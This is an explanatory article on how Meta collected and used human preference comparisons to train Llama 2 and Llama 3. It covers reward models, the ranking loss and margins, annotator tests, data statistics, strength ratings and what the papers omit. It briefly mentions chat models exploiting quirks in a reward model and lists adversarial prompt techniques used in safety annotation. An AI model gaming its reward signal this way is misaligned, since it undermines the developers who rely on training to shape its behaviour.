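# Human preference annotation in Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4

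## How human comparisons train a chat model, and what Meta reported for Llama 2

Human preference annotation is a method of collecting training data for chat models. A developer pays annotators to read two of a language model's responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer then trains the model to produce more responses like the ones annotators preferred.

Meta has used this method on Llama, its family of language models that anyone can download. It described the work in detail in papers on Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, but said almost nothing about human feedback when it released Llama 4 in 2025. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls its preference annotation process "similar to Llama 2" and describes the changes.

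A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, teaches the model grammar and many facts, but does not yet make it an assistant. Given a question, a pre-trained model may continue with more questions instead of answering. All later training is called post-training, and this is the stage that uses human feedback.

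The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce target responses. For Llama 2, one annotator wrote a prompt asking for a poem about the first ten chemical elements, then wrote the poem. Training on such an example raises the probability the model assigns to each token of the poem. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) computed the training error only on the response tokens, so the model learned to answer prompts but not to write them.

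### Why developers ask for comparisons

The main argument for preference annotation is that annotators only have to recognize a good response, whereas SFT requires someone to write one.

Many members of the Llama 2 team at first preferred written answers, because a written answer carries information in every token, while a comparison of two long responses yields a single choice. By the end of the project, the team preferred comparisons. Touvron and colleagues explained that even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and a model trained on their answers learns from the careless ones too. The skill of the best annotators also limits what the model can learn by imitation. Someone comparing two responses, however, can reward a better one than they could write themselves, much as people who cannot paint can still judge a painting. The team also found comparisons cheaper and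 faster, though it gave no prices.

This is Meta's explanation of its own decision, and some parts are better supported than others. The paper shows the worst responses gradually disappearing from the SFT model to later versions trained on preferences, which fits the claim that comparisons remove bad writing. Meta also claims that annotators are more consistent when they compare responses than when they write them, but it qualifies this with "arguably" and reports no measurement.

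Comparisons are noisy too. To evaluate the finished models, Meta had three annotators independently judge each pair of responses for helpfulness on a seven-point scale. Their agreement, on a statistic where 1.0 is perfect, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two models were about equally good. Annotators who judged whether single responses broke safety rules agreed far more often, with scores between 0.70 and 0.95. These figures come from evaluation rather than the collection of training data, but the work was similar. They suggest that there is often no settled answer about which response is more helpful.

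### From a choice to a score

The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. These labels don't measure how good either response is, so a valid pair can contain two poor responses or two excellent ones.

Annotators cannot read every response that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses in their place. It takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Meta built its reward models from checkpoints (saved copies) of the chat model, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. It started from the chat model so that both models would have the same knowledge. A reward model that lacked information the chat model had could give high scores to made-up claims stated confidently.

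Training compares the two scores in each preference pair. If c is the score of the chosen response and r the score of the rejected one, the basic ranking loss is

loss = −log σ(c − r), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here that value serves as the reward model's estimate of the probability that an annotator would prefer the chosen response. The loss is small when this probability is high and grows quickly as the probability falls.

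Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected response 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the difference would be −1.5, the probability about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Training would then push to raise the chosen score and lower the rejected one more than four times as hard. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69.

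The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both doesn't change it, so the loss doesn't set a zero point or a minimum score for a good response. Meta added a margin to this formula so that the loss also took into account annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred a response.

Touvron and colleagues took the basic loss from OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) treats InstructGPT (March 2022) as the canonical version of the method. It first applies SFT on human demonstrations, then trains a reward model on human comparisons, and finally uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly updates the chat model to raise its scores from the reward model.

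Developers can also use the same data in other ways. In rejection sampling, the developer has the model generate several responses to a prompt, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and trains the model on it as in SFT. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs, with no reward model in the loss. Meta trained Llama 2 with rejection sampling, adding PPO in the last stage, and trained Llama 3 with rejection sampling and DPO.

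To test how well its reward models predicted annotators' choices, Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch and checked how often the models scored the chosen response higher. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The helpfulness reward model reached 63.2 percent on the helpfulness test, and the safety reward model reached 64.5 percent on the safety test. OpenAI's GPT-4, which Meta simply asked to pick the better answer, scored 58.6 percent on helpfulness and 58.1 percent on safety. The reward models could not have come near 100 percent, because many of the pairs were close calls on which annotators also agreed less with one another. Accuracy was still rising with more data when the paper appeared, which Meta took as a sign that further annotation would help.

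### How Llama 2 moved from writing to comparing

Training for Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of Llama 2, began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on public instruction data. The team found much of the third-party data too uniform and too low in quality, particularly for dialogue. It set aside millions of those examples and paid vendors for a much smaller number of carefully written ones, which notably improved results. Model performance also differed markedly depending on which vendor's annotation platform supplied the data.

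Meta stopped collecting written answers at 27,540 because the team judged that tens of thousands were enough. The team also examined 180 examples by hand, comparing the human-written answers with answers from the newly trained model. The model's answers were often competitive with the human ones, so the team concluded that it could put more of its annotation effort into preference comparisons.

This is weak evidence. The sample is under 1 percent of the written set, the developers themselves were the judges, and the paper's only measure of the result is the word "often". But a modest finding was enough to justify the decision. If the model already writes about as well as the annotators, it learns little from another written answer, whether the true rate of ties is 40 percent or 60 percent.

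Meta made the same change in its safety work, but sooner. Annotators wrote prompts designed to draw out harmful responses and then wrote safe answers to them. After a few thousand of these, Meta switched entirely to comparisons, because the model's safe responses were often more detailed than what the average annotator wrote.

### The Llama 2 comparisons

Annotators wrote a prompt, then chose between two model responses according to written criteria. Meta chose this format over others mainly because it allowed the widest variety of prompts. The responses came from two different variants of the model, with different settings for temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Without those differences, the two responses would often have been nearly identical, and comparing them would have taught a reward model very little. Annotators had to pick one response even when they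 were unsure, and they also rated how much better it was on a four-level scale.

Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines for each. The two aims can conflict, since detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful to the person asking, but Meta's safety guidelines classed them as unsafe. Separate guidelines let annotators judge one aim at a time, without having to decide how much weight to give each. Meta trained a separate reward model on each kind of judgment.

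For safety, annotators wrote prompts that they believed would provoke a bad response, then chose the safest of the model's answers. The instructions sorted these prompts by topic and technique. The topics were criminal activity, hateful or harmful behavior, and unqualified advice on matters such as medicine or law. The techniques included false premises, deliberate misspelling, role play and languages other than English. Under the guidelines, a good answer should deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and then give further information where possible. Meta revised the guidelines as new risks came up.

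Safety comparisons also included a label for whether each response was safe. In 47 percent of the safety data both responses were safe, in 35 percent both were unsafe, and in 18 percent the annotator preferred a safe response to an unsafe one. Preferences alone cannot identify pairs in which both responses are unsafe, because one response is always marked as better. Meta added a term to the loss that trained the safety reward model to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones, and the share of unsafe responses it identified rose from 73.0 to 90.4 percent.

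Meta excluded from the data every example in which an annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would also find the safer response better.

Meta collected new comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Each improvement in the chat model changed the kind of responses it produced, and a reward model trained only on older responses can quickly lose accuracy on new ones. So before each new version of the chat model, Meta gathered comparisons of responses from the latest existing version. It also included some responses from the version before that, so the same comparisons showed whether the newer model was better.

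The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, and the final three made up about 45 percent of the total. Meta attributed the growth to the hiring of more annotators and to annotators working faster as they got used to the work. Annotators also moved from fairly simple prompts to complex ones meant to teach the model new skills. Meta asked for more conversations with several turns, and the average length of an example, including the earlier conversation, rose from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last.

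Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in total, or roughly 51 for every written answer. The public helpfulness and harmlessness datasets from Anthropic, another AI developer, contained about 166,000 between them. The largest public set that Meta used, drawn from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, contained just over a million, but each example was a single question with its answers, whereas Meta's conversations averaged 3.9 turns.

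Meta trained its reward models on its own comparisons and about 1.5 million public ones. It had used the public data as a stopgap while the first batches of its own came in, and kept it because it did no measurable harm and might make it harder for the chat model to exploit quirks in the reward model.

### Who made the choices

These labels all reflect the annotators' judgment. To select annotators, Meta gave candidates four tests, which the paper's appendix describes.

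| Test | Content | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90 percent on the first part, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions covering sensitive topics, the ranking of answers and two pieces of writing | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80 percent of answers, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| 3 | 31 questions on grading answers and ranking several answers to one prompt | Agreement with the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 |
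| 4 | Written responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

The third test most resembles preference annotation, and its answer key came from Meta's own team members. Candidates passed if they shared the team's preferences in at least 27 of 31 cases. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also means that the "human preferences" in the Llama 2 data are those of people whom Meta selected for agreeing with its staff and then instructed with its guidelines. These preferences are poor evidence of what the general public would have preferred. The appendix does not give the number of annotators, their pay or where they lived.

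Meta also had a team of content managers read the finished annotations by hand and approve the ones that would go into training. An approved annotation had to fit the earlier conversation, follow the instructions in the prompt, contain no grammar or spelling errors, and avoid criminal, dangerous, abusive or sexually explicit content. Reviewers could fix small problems themselves, but they rejected annotations that needed major changes and sent them back with comments.

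These criteria seem to be rules for written answers, since a choice between two model responses has no spelling to correct. The appendix describes no separate procedure for checking whether a choice was sound, such as having a second annotator repeat it. The safeguards it describes for comparisons came earlier, in the tests and the guidelines.

### The documents in order

Meta's public account of this work runs from the summer of 2023 to the spring of 2025.

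- July 18, 2023: Meta (2023) released Llama 2, free for research and commercial use, and pointed readers to the research paper for its fine-tuning methods.
- April 18, 2024: Meta (2024) released the first two Llama 3 models and promised a paper later. The announcement listed SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO, and credited some of the biggest gains in quality to careful selection of data and repeated checks on annotators' work. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, from the company that hosts many open models, put the training data at over 10 million human-annotated samples. A "sample" need not be a comparison, so this figure does not compare directly with the 1.4 million for Llama 2.
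- July 23, 2024: Meta released Llama 3.1 together with the promised paper, whose results all concern the 3.1 models. PPO was gone from the recipe. The paper reports that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) added that models, and not people, had produced the vast majority of the SFT examples.
- April 5, 2025: Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced a new sequence of light SFT, then online reinforcement learning (in which the current model generates responses, has them scored and is updated repeatedly), then light DPO. It did not describe any collection of human preferences. Meta has since moved on to newer models under the name Muse, which Meta's *Llama 4* page lists alongside the Llama models.

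## How Llama 3's comparisons were collected over six rounds

Meta trained the Llama 3 chat models in six rounds. In each round, annotators compared responses from the latest models, and Meta used the results to train new models, which supplied the responses for the next round. The annotators' basic task had changed little since Llama 2. Most of the changes were to the models and the prompts they received.

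Meta's description of the process in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* applies mainly to the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

### One round, step by step

After each round, Meta gave annotators several new models. These could differ in their training method or mixture of training data, so one might be stronger at code than another. An annotator wrote a prompt, and two of the models each produced a response. The annotator chose the better response and rated how much better it was on a four-level scale. Meta also encouraged annotators to improve the chosen response by editing it or giving the model feedback. The conversation then continued with another prompt and comparison.

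Meta later split each conversation into training examples, one for each turn. Each example contains that turn's prompt, any earlier conversation and a response.

Suppose an annotator plays the customer of an online shop and writes, "My parcel is four days late. Please send me a short apology." One model produces two sentences that apologize for the delay and acknowledge that waiting is frustrating. Another produces four paragraphs that apologize three times and promise a full refund, although nobody has mentioned refunds. The annotator chooses the short reply, then asks when the parcel will arrive. This time one response asks for the order number, and the other gives a delivery day that the model has made up. The annotator chooses the request for the order number. From this invented conversation, Meta would get two preference pairs:

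| Pair | Earlier conversation | Newest prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Request for a short apology | Two-sentence apology | Four paragraphs with a promised refund |
| 2 | The request and the two-sentence apology | Question about the arrival date | Request for the order number | Made-up delivery day |

The second pair is written as if the chosen apology stayed in the conversation and the rejected one was dropped. Meta states this rule for conversations in which the model uses tools such as a search engine, but doesn't state it explicitly for ordinary ones.

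Splitting conversations produces more training examples from the same work, but the examples overlap. Both pairs above come from one annotator's conversation about a late parcel, and the second includes the first prompt and its chosen response. A thousand comparisons from 250 conversations are therefore less varied than a thousand from separate conversations.

After each round of comparisons, Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data gathered so far. It used this model to select responses for SFT, then applied DPO, mainly with the newest batches of comparisons. In the next round, annotators compared responses from the improved models.

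A round ends with newly trained models and can include several batches of comparisons, so it is different from one of the weekly batches that Meta reported for Llama 2. Meta gives no dates for the six rounds and doesn't identify the models that answered prompts in the first round, before any Llama 3 chat model existed.

### What the comparisons contained

Meta divides the comparisons into four domains in its statistics. General English is broad and includes factual questions and requests with precise instructions. The last row gives Meta's own Llama 2 comparisons for reference.

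| Domain | Share of comparisons | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per response | Tokens per example | Turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 36.4 | 271.2 | 1,000.4 | 4.1 |
| Coding | 6.93% | 113.8 | 462.9 | 1,621.0 | 3.2 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 46.6 | 129.9 | 707.7 | 1.6 |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 77.1 | 420.9 | 1,299.4 | 1.8 |
| All Llama 3 | 100% | 44.5 | 284.0 | 1,041.6 | 3.8 |
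| All Llama 2 | – | 31.4 | 234.1 | 798.5 | 3.9 |

More than 80 percent of comparisons came from general English. Its share of dialogues was probably lower, because general English dialogues ran longer and each one yielded more comparisons. If the turn counts are averages over dialogues, general English made up about 70 percent of dialogues.

Code and reasoning made up a smaller share of the comparisons than of the SFT examples. Coding was 14.89 percent of the SFT examples, about twice its share of the comparisons, and reasoning and tools were 21.19 percent, more than three times their share. One likely reason is that Meta could check this material in other ways, by running a program or comparing a mathematical result with a known answer, but no such test can determine which of two letters is better written.

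The prompt column appears to count only the newest message. A prompt and a response together average 328.5 tokens, while a whole example averages 1,041.6. Most of the difference must be earlier conversation, which would make up about two-thirds of a typical example.

The average example was 30 percent longer in tokens than in Llama 2, and the average response was 21 percent longer. The text itself grew more than that, because Llama 3's tokens are longer. They averaged 3.94 characters on a sample of English, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2. At those rates, the average example grew 62 percent, from about 2,500 characters to 4,100, and the average response grew 51 percent, from about 740 to 1,120.

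These conversions are rough because they assume that Meta counted each dataset with that model's own tokens, and they apply an English rate to code and other languages. In its April 2024 announcement, Meta gave a smaller difference, with Llama 3 needing up to 15 percent fewer tokens than Llama 2 for the same text. By that figure, examples became at most 53 percent longer. The Llama 2 total also includes safety comparisons, while the Llama 3 table has no separate row for safety.

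Meta took the longer prompts and responses as a sign that Llama 3 had trained on more complex tasks. The responses are weak evidence, since models wrote them and can become wordier even when the tasks are no harder. The prompts are better evidence because annotators wrote them. Some of their growth could still come from a different mix of subjects, since coding prompts were three times as long as general English prompts. But even the general English prompts, at 36.4 tokens, were longer than the Llama 2 average of 31.4. The number of turns hardly changed, so the extra length came from longer messages.

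### Why the prompts became harder

After each round, as the models improved, Meta made the prompts more complex to target areas where the models still lagged. It also reviewed the collected data and gave annotators feedback on their work.

Easy prompts become less useful as a model improves. An early model might answer the parcel request with a rambling letter or leave out the apology, and a comparison would help correct that. Once every model can write a decent short apology, the annotator has to choose between two good ones based on small matters of taste, which annotators often disagree about.

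Hard prompts produce errors that comparisons can help correct. In its April announcement, Meta explained that when a model struggles with a question, it sometimes produces the right reasoning but does not reliably select it over wrong reasoning. Training on preference rankings taught the model to select the right reasoning, and Meta credited this training with large improvements in reasoning and coding.

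This works only if annotators see a right answer next to a wrong one. Suppose two models each solve a certain problem with probability p, independently of each other. The chance that exactly one of them solves it is

2p(1 − p).

The most useful prompts are those that the current models get right about half the time, because half of the comparisons will then pair a right answer with a wrong one. If each model succeeds 95 percent of the time, only 9.5 percent of comparisons will do so. The figure is the same at 5 percent, because both models usually fail. As the models improve with each round, the most useful prompts get harder.

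Real comparisons are less clear-cut because a response can be partly right, and Meta doesn't report choosing prompts by success rate. It also doesn't explain how it made the prompts harder. It may have given annotators new instructions, assigned them topics or supplied some prompts itself. Meta gives more detail about mathematics. It identified skills on which the model did poorly, drew up a classification of mathematical skills and asked people to write questions to match. Those questions were for training the model in general, and Meta doesn't link them to preference comparisons.

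### Expert models for code and other languages

Harder prompts don't help much if neither model can answer them. If both responses to a coding request crash, the annotator can still mark one as better, but the label only shows which broken program seemed less bad. With many such pairs, the reward model's training data would contain few examples of working code.

Meta therefore trained two expert models, one for code and one for languages other than English, partly so that annotators would have better responses to compare. For each, it copied the main model partway through pre-training and continued training the copy on a different mixture of text.

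For the code expert, this continued training used 1 trillion tokens, more than 85 percent of them code, compared with about 17 percent of the main model's data. Toward the end, Meta trained the expert on longer inputs, up to 16,000 tokens, drawn from whole software repositories, where one file may depend on another. It then post-trained the expert in a similar way to the main model, but with data chosen mainly for code. Meta used the expert to collect annotations on code in all later rounds and to generate responses to coding prompts for rejection sampling.

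The multilingual expert trained on 90 percent multilingual data, compared with about 8 percent for the main model. Meta used it to collect annotations in languages other than English until the main model had finished pre-training. The largest Llama 3 models were still in training when Meta released the first two in April 2024.

Expert responses also have the drawback that an expert's code may contain different mistakes from the main model's, so comparing them can miss the errors that most need correcting. The reward model has to score the main model's responses, and the Llama 2 team had found that reward models can quickly lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of responses. Meta could limit this problem by pairing an expert with a general model, but it doesn't report how often it did so, or any test of whether annotations collected with the experts led to a better final model.

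Even with an expert model, annotators' knowledge limited what Llama 3 could learn from comparisons. Someone who can't tell whether a program is correct may choose the one with the neater explanation. Meta gave annotators' limited knowledge as one reason for generating large amounts of code data automatically, along with lower cost and greater scale.

### Comparing how well models follow a system prompt

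Meta used some of the general English comparisons to make Llama 3 easier for developers to control with a system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation and that applies throughout it. Meta calls this steerability, and it concentrated on instructions about length, format, tone and the character the model should play.

Annotators wrote the system prompts, then talked with the models and judged how consistently each one followed the instructions throughout the conversation. Meta used the resulting preferences in reward modeling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO.

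In Meta's published example, the model is a cheerful meal planner for a family of two adults, three teenagers and two preschoolers. It must plan two or three days at a time, as the user prefers, or three if the user doesn't specify. It must use leftovers in the second day's meals and keep weekday meals quick. It must also ask whether the family approves of the plan, and write a shopping list only after they approve.

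These comparisons needed several turns because a model can follow every instruction in its first response and then fail to use the shopping list two messages later. An annotator who saw only the first response would miss that failure.

A system prompt can also change what makes a response better. In the parcel conversation, the customer asked for a short apology but set no exact limit, so another annotator might have forgiven the long reply for its warmth. If the shop's system prompt limited replies to two sentences and banned promises of refunds, the long reply would break both rules. Annotators should agree more often when they have explicit rules to apply.

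Meta doesn't give the number of steerability comparisons, which are part of the general English total. It also doesn't report how it weighed instruction-following against other qualities, such as accuracy.

### What the paper leaves out

The paper describes the procedure in much more detail than the annotators or the amount of data they produced. Its account of the preference data doesn't give the number of comparisons, either in total or for any round, so the percentages in the table above can't be converted to counts. For Llama 2, Meta had published the size of each of the 14 batches.

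Meta also doesn't report how often annotators agreed with one another on these comparisons. It mentions a "quality analysis and human evaluation process" for checking the data but gives no results from it, so readers can't tell how noisy the labels were or whether harder prompts made them noisier.

Meta didn't publish the annotation guidelines either, so it's unclear whether annotators were told to prefer short answers when a user asked for brevity, or how to treat a well-written response that contained a factual error. The paper also omits the number of annotators, their pay, their locations, the vendors that supplied them and how Meta chose them. It doesn't say whether programmers compared the code. Meta reports using linguists and native speakers for languages other than English, but it does so when describing its SFT data.

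Meta calls the process similar to Llama 2's, so it may have reused the earlier guidelines and entrance tests, but the paper doesn't confirm this. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six families of language models and found nothing about hiring, selecting or preparing annotators for any Llama model after Llama 2. Chalkidis also questioned whether the Llama 2 tests applied to people who compared responses, since Meta had described the tests in connection with written answers.

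In the early rounds, Meta noticed too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in its data, and it wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. Chalkidis could not determine whether Meta applied these rules to the preference data or only to the SFT data. If annotators had often rewarded effusive apologies, cleaning only the SFT data would leave that preference in the data that trained the reward model, which might then keep selecting effusive responses.

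The Llama 3 paper describes the use of preference data in both reward modeling and DPO, although Chalkidis's audit found no information on how Meta used such data after Llama 2. The missing information is mainly about the annotators and the size and quality of the data.

### The count of 10 million examples

Meta came closest to giving a total in the April 2024 model card (a summary that a developer publishes alongside a model) for the first Llama 3 models. It listed "over 10M human-annotated examples", the same figure that Hugging Face reported, in addition to public instruction datasets. Meta also said that none of the data came from users of its products.

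Meta did not say what it counted as an example. The parcel conversation could be one example, two if Meta counted comparisons, or four if it counted each response the annotator judged. An edited apology might add another. If the ten million examples were comparisons, at 3.8 per conversation, they would come from about 2.6 million conversations. If they were judged responses, they would make only 5 million comparisons. The total could also include prompts and answers that people wrote for SFT.

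Meta had used the phrase before, in the Llama 2 model card, which reported "over one million new human-annotated examples". The comparisons and written answers that Meta collected for that model total about 1.45 million, which is consistent with counting each comparison once. If Meta counted the same way in 2024, it had collected roughly seven times as many comparisons for Llama 3. This is a reasonable guess, but "over one million" is loose enough to fit other counting methods.

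Even if the guess is right, the figure doesn't supply the total missing from the paper. The April card covers two smaller models that Meta intended for use in English, while the paper's statistics describe data for the July models and include comparisons in other languages. Multiplying the card's 10 million by the paper's 5.19 percent multilingual share would therefore combine figures from two releases.

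Meta stopped publishing a count of human annotations with the July models. The card for the smallest of them, *Llama 3.1 8B*, instead lists "over 25M synthetically generated examples", meaning examples that models wrote. The card's safety training section also mentions human-generated data from vendors, but does not name the vendors or give the amount of data they supplied.

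## The four-level rating of preference strength

Llama 3's annotators rated the response they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. The scale had no level for a tie, so even two nearly identical responses became a preference pair, probably with the lowest rating.

In the conversation about the late parcel, an annotator might rate the request for an order number "significantly better" than the made-up delivery day, which could leave the customer waiting at home for nothing. The preference would be marginal between two honest apologies that differ only in their greeting. Meta names the levels but doesn't publish definitions, so outsiders can't tell how annotators were supposed to choose between them.

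The boundaries between the levels mattered because Meta trained Llama 3 only on preference pairs from the top two. For Llama 2, it had used pairs from every level and built the rating into the reward model's loss.

### What the rating measures

Strength is different from confidence. An annotator can be certain that one response is slightly better because the other has a typo. An annotator can also know that one of two conflicting proofs must be badly wrong without being able to tell which. Touvron and colleagues labeled Llama 2's lowest level "negligibly better / unsure", which combined strength and confidence. Llama 3's lowest level, "marginally better", describes only strength.

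In practice, strength and confidence probably go together. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, using HelpSteer3, a public NVIDIA dataset in which several annotators rated each pair. They compared one annotator's rating with the others' on pairs where the others agreed about which response was better. That annotator agreed with the others in 96.35 percent of cases when the others' average preference was weak, and in every case when it was stronger.

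The perfect score probably owes much to how the data was cleaned. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recorded ratings from −3 to +3, with no zero and the sign showing which response was better. It kept the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped the pair if those differed by more than two points. A disagreement about which response was better could therefore stay in the data only if all three preferences were slight, such as one −1 and two +1s. The audit used about three ratings per pair, which suggests that it worked from this cleaned data. If so, the cleaning had already removed every such disagreement that involved a stronger preference. Khorasani and colleagues themselves warn against reading strength as a calibrated measure of confidence.

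Strength is also different from quality, because a strength rating describes only the difference between two responses. "Slightly better" can apply to two excellent answers or two terrible ones. To measure quality when checking Llama 2's reward models, Meta had three annotators score individual responses from 1 to 7. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of judgment on the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Larger gaps in helpfulness scores went with stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two responses had the same score on the five-point scale, annotators still preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases, and subtracting the scores would have missed those preferences.

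Meta used another scale to compare the finished Llama 3 with competitors such as GPT-4. The scale had seven points: much better, better and slightly better in each direction, with "about the same" in the middle. Meta counted a win only when annotators rated a response better or much better. It applied the same cutoff when it selected training data.

### The margin in Llama 2's loss

The basic ranking loss uses only the direction of a preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m that depended on the strength rating:

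loss = −log σ(c − r − m).

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1, it is 0.69, the same as for two equal scores without a margin. With a margin of 3, it is 2.13, and training pushes the scores apart more than three times as hard as it would without a margin. The chosen response would have to lead by 4 points to bring the loss back down to 0.31. The reward model thus learns to give very different scores to responses that annotators considered very different.

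Meta tried two sets of margins. The table shows both, with the accuracy of the resulting helpfulness reward models on Meta's test pairs. The last column is for the final model.

| Rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy with no margin | Accuracy with small margin | Accuracy with large margin | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
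| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| All test pairs | – | – | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% | 63.2% |

Accuracy depended far more on the rating than on the margin. The final model agreed with annotators on four out of five pairs they rated as significantly different, but did little better than chance on pairs at the lowest level. Its overall accuracy was 63.2 percent, below the simple average of 66.0 percent across the four levels, so the test set must have been weighted toward weak preferences.

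The margins raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point overall and 1.6 points on the pairs with the strongest preferences, where they helped most. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons per batch, which gives a test set of at most about 14,000 and a sampling error of at least 0.4 points on each overall figure. The differences between models are more reliable than that because every model was tested on the same pairs, but Meta reports no repeated training runs. The large margin also made accuracy on the pairs with the weakest preferences slightly lower than it was with no margin.

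As a side effect, the margin pushed scores toward two extremes, one high and one low, and the larger margin did so more strongly. Touvron and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning methods such as PPO can be sensitive to this kind of change, because they train on the size of the score. Rejection sampling is less sensitive because it only selects the highest-scoring response.

### What Meta changed for Llama 3

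Meta removed the margin from Llama 3's reward model, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions this decision and says the more common practice is to train only on which response annotators preferred. Using the strength of preferences has helped some models, but it hasn't become standard.

Meta's explanation is plausible. If annotators nearly always prefer accurate answers to invented ones but are split on greetings, a reward model with enough comparisons can learn that accuracy matters more, even if nobody rates the strength of a preference. An explicit rating helps most when comparisons are scarce. The gain in Llama 2 was also only half a point, so there was little to lose.

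For both reward modeling and DPO, Meta kept the pairs rated "significantly better" or "better" and discarded those with "similar responses". This phrase could refer to a separate check for similar wording, but it probably means pairs with weak ratings, because the Llama 2 paper used it that way.

The filter may also have made the margin less useful, because the margin depends on the preference level and only two levels were left after filtering. Meta doesn't say whether it tested the margin before or after it began discarding weak pairs.

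The Llama 3 paper gives no numbers for either decision. It doesn't compare reward models with and without the margin at different amounts of data, or models trained with and without the weak pairs. It also doesn't report how many comparisons fell into each level, so the share that Meta discarded is unknown. As a rough guide, about 43 percent of the pairs with an overall preference in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data were rated "slightly better," and Llama 3's rule would have discarded all of them.

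### The case for discarding weak preferences

Meta doesn't spell out its reasoning for the filter, but the case for it seems to depend on four claims:

1. A weak rating identifies a pair whose responses differ little in quality.
2. Annotators' choices on such pairs are unreliable.
3. Training on unreliable choices does more harm than good, or at least wastes computing power.
4. Enough strong preferences remain after the weak ones are gone.

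Llama 2 provides good evidence that weak choices are unreliable. When responses were similar, its annotators agreed with one another less and its reward models predicted their choices poorly. Together, these findings suggest a lot of noise in the labels, although the low accuracy alone could also mean that the reward models failed to detect small but real differences.

It's less clear that noisy labels do harm, because they can still push the model in the right direction on average, though by less per pair than cleaner labels. Suppose annotators pick the better response in 60 percent of pairs where their preference is weak and 90 percent where it is strong. Of 100 weak labels, 60 push the model in the right direction and 40 in the wrong one, for a net push of 20 toward the better responses. For 100 strong labels, the net push is 80.

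This changes if the mistakes have a pattern. An annotator who can't find a real difference may choose the longer response or the one with neater formatting. Thousands of these weak preferences could then train the reward model to score longer responses higher, and discarding them would remove a bias as well as noise. Meta could have checked how often the longer response won at each level, but it reports no such analysis.

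### Annotators with different thresholds

The filter also relies on annotators using the levels in similar ways. Suppose two annotators perceive the same differences in quality, on a scale from 0 to 5, but one calls a response "better" when the difference is at least 2 and the other only when it is at least 3. They agree about which response is better in every pair, yet when the difference is 2.5, Meta keeps the first annotator's label and discards the second's.

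Suppose two annotators each rate 100 pairs with differences spread evenly over the scale, and the first uses stronger words than the second. If Meta keeps 60 labels from the first and 40 from the second, the model learns more from the first annotator's tastes only because of that person's wording. Llama 2's margin would also have treated the two annotators differently, but it would have kept all 200 pairs. One advantage of the filter is that disagreement over where "better" ends and "significantly better" begins doesn't affect it.

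Real annotators seem to differ like this. Scale AI supplied the annotators for HelpSteer3's general, science and coding prompts, and they most often chose "better". Another vendor, Translated, supplied the multilingual annotators, whose ratings clustered around the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so produced smaller differences between responses. If Meta's vendors differed in the same way, a single cutoff would have removed more of one vendor's work, and perhaps more of the data in some languages.

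Agreement on ratings is low in other datasets too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports agreement of 0.268, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, for MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Large disagreements lower this statistic more than small ones, so it reflects both which response annotators chose and how strongly they preferred it. The figure for HelpSteer2's preference ratings was 0.489 before cleaning. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.878 by keeping the three closest ratings for each pair and dropping pairs where those three were far apart or averaged about zero.

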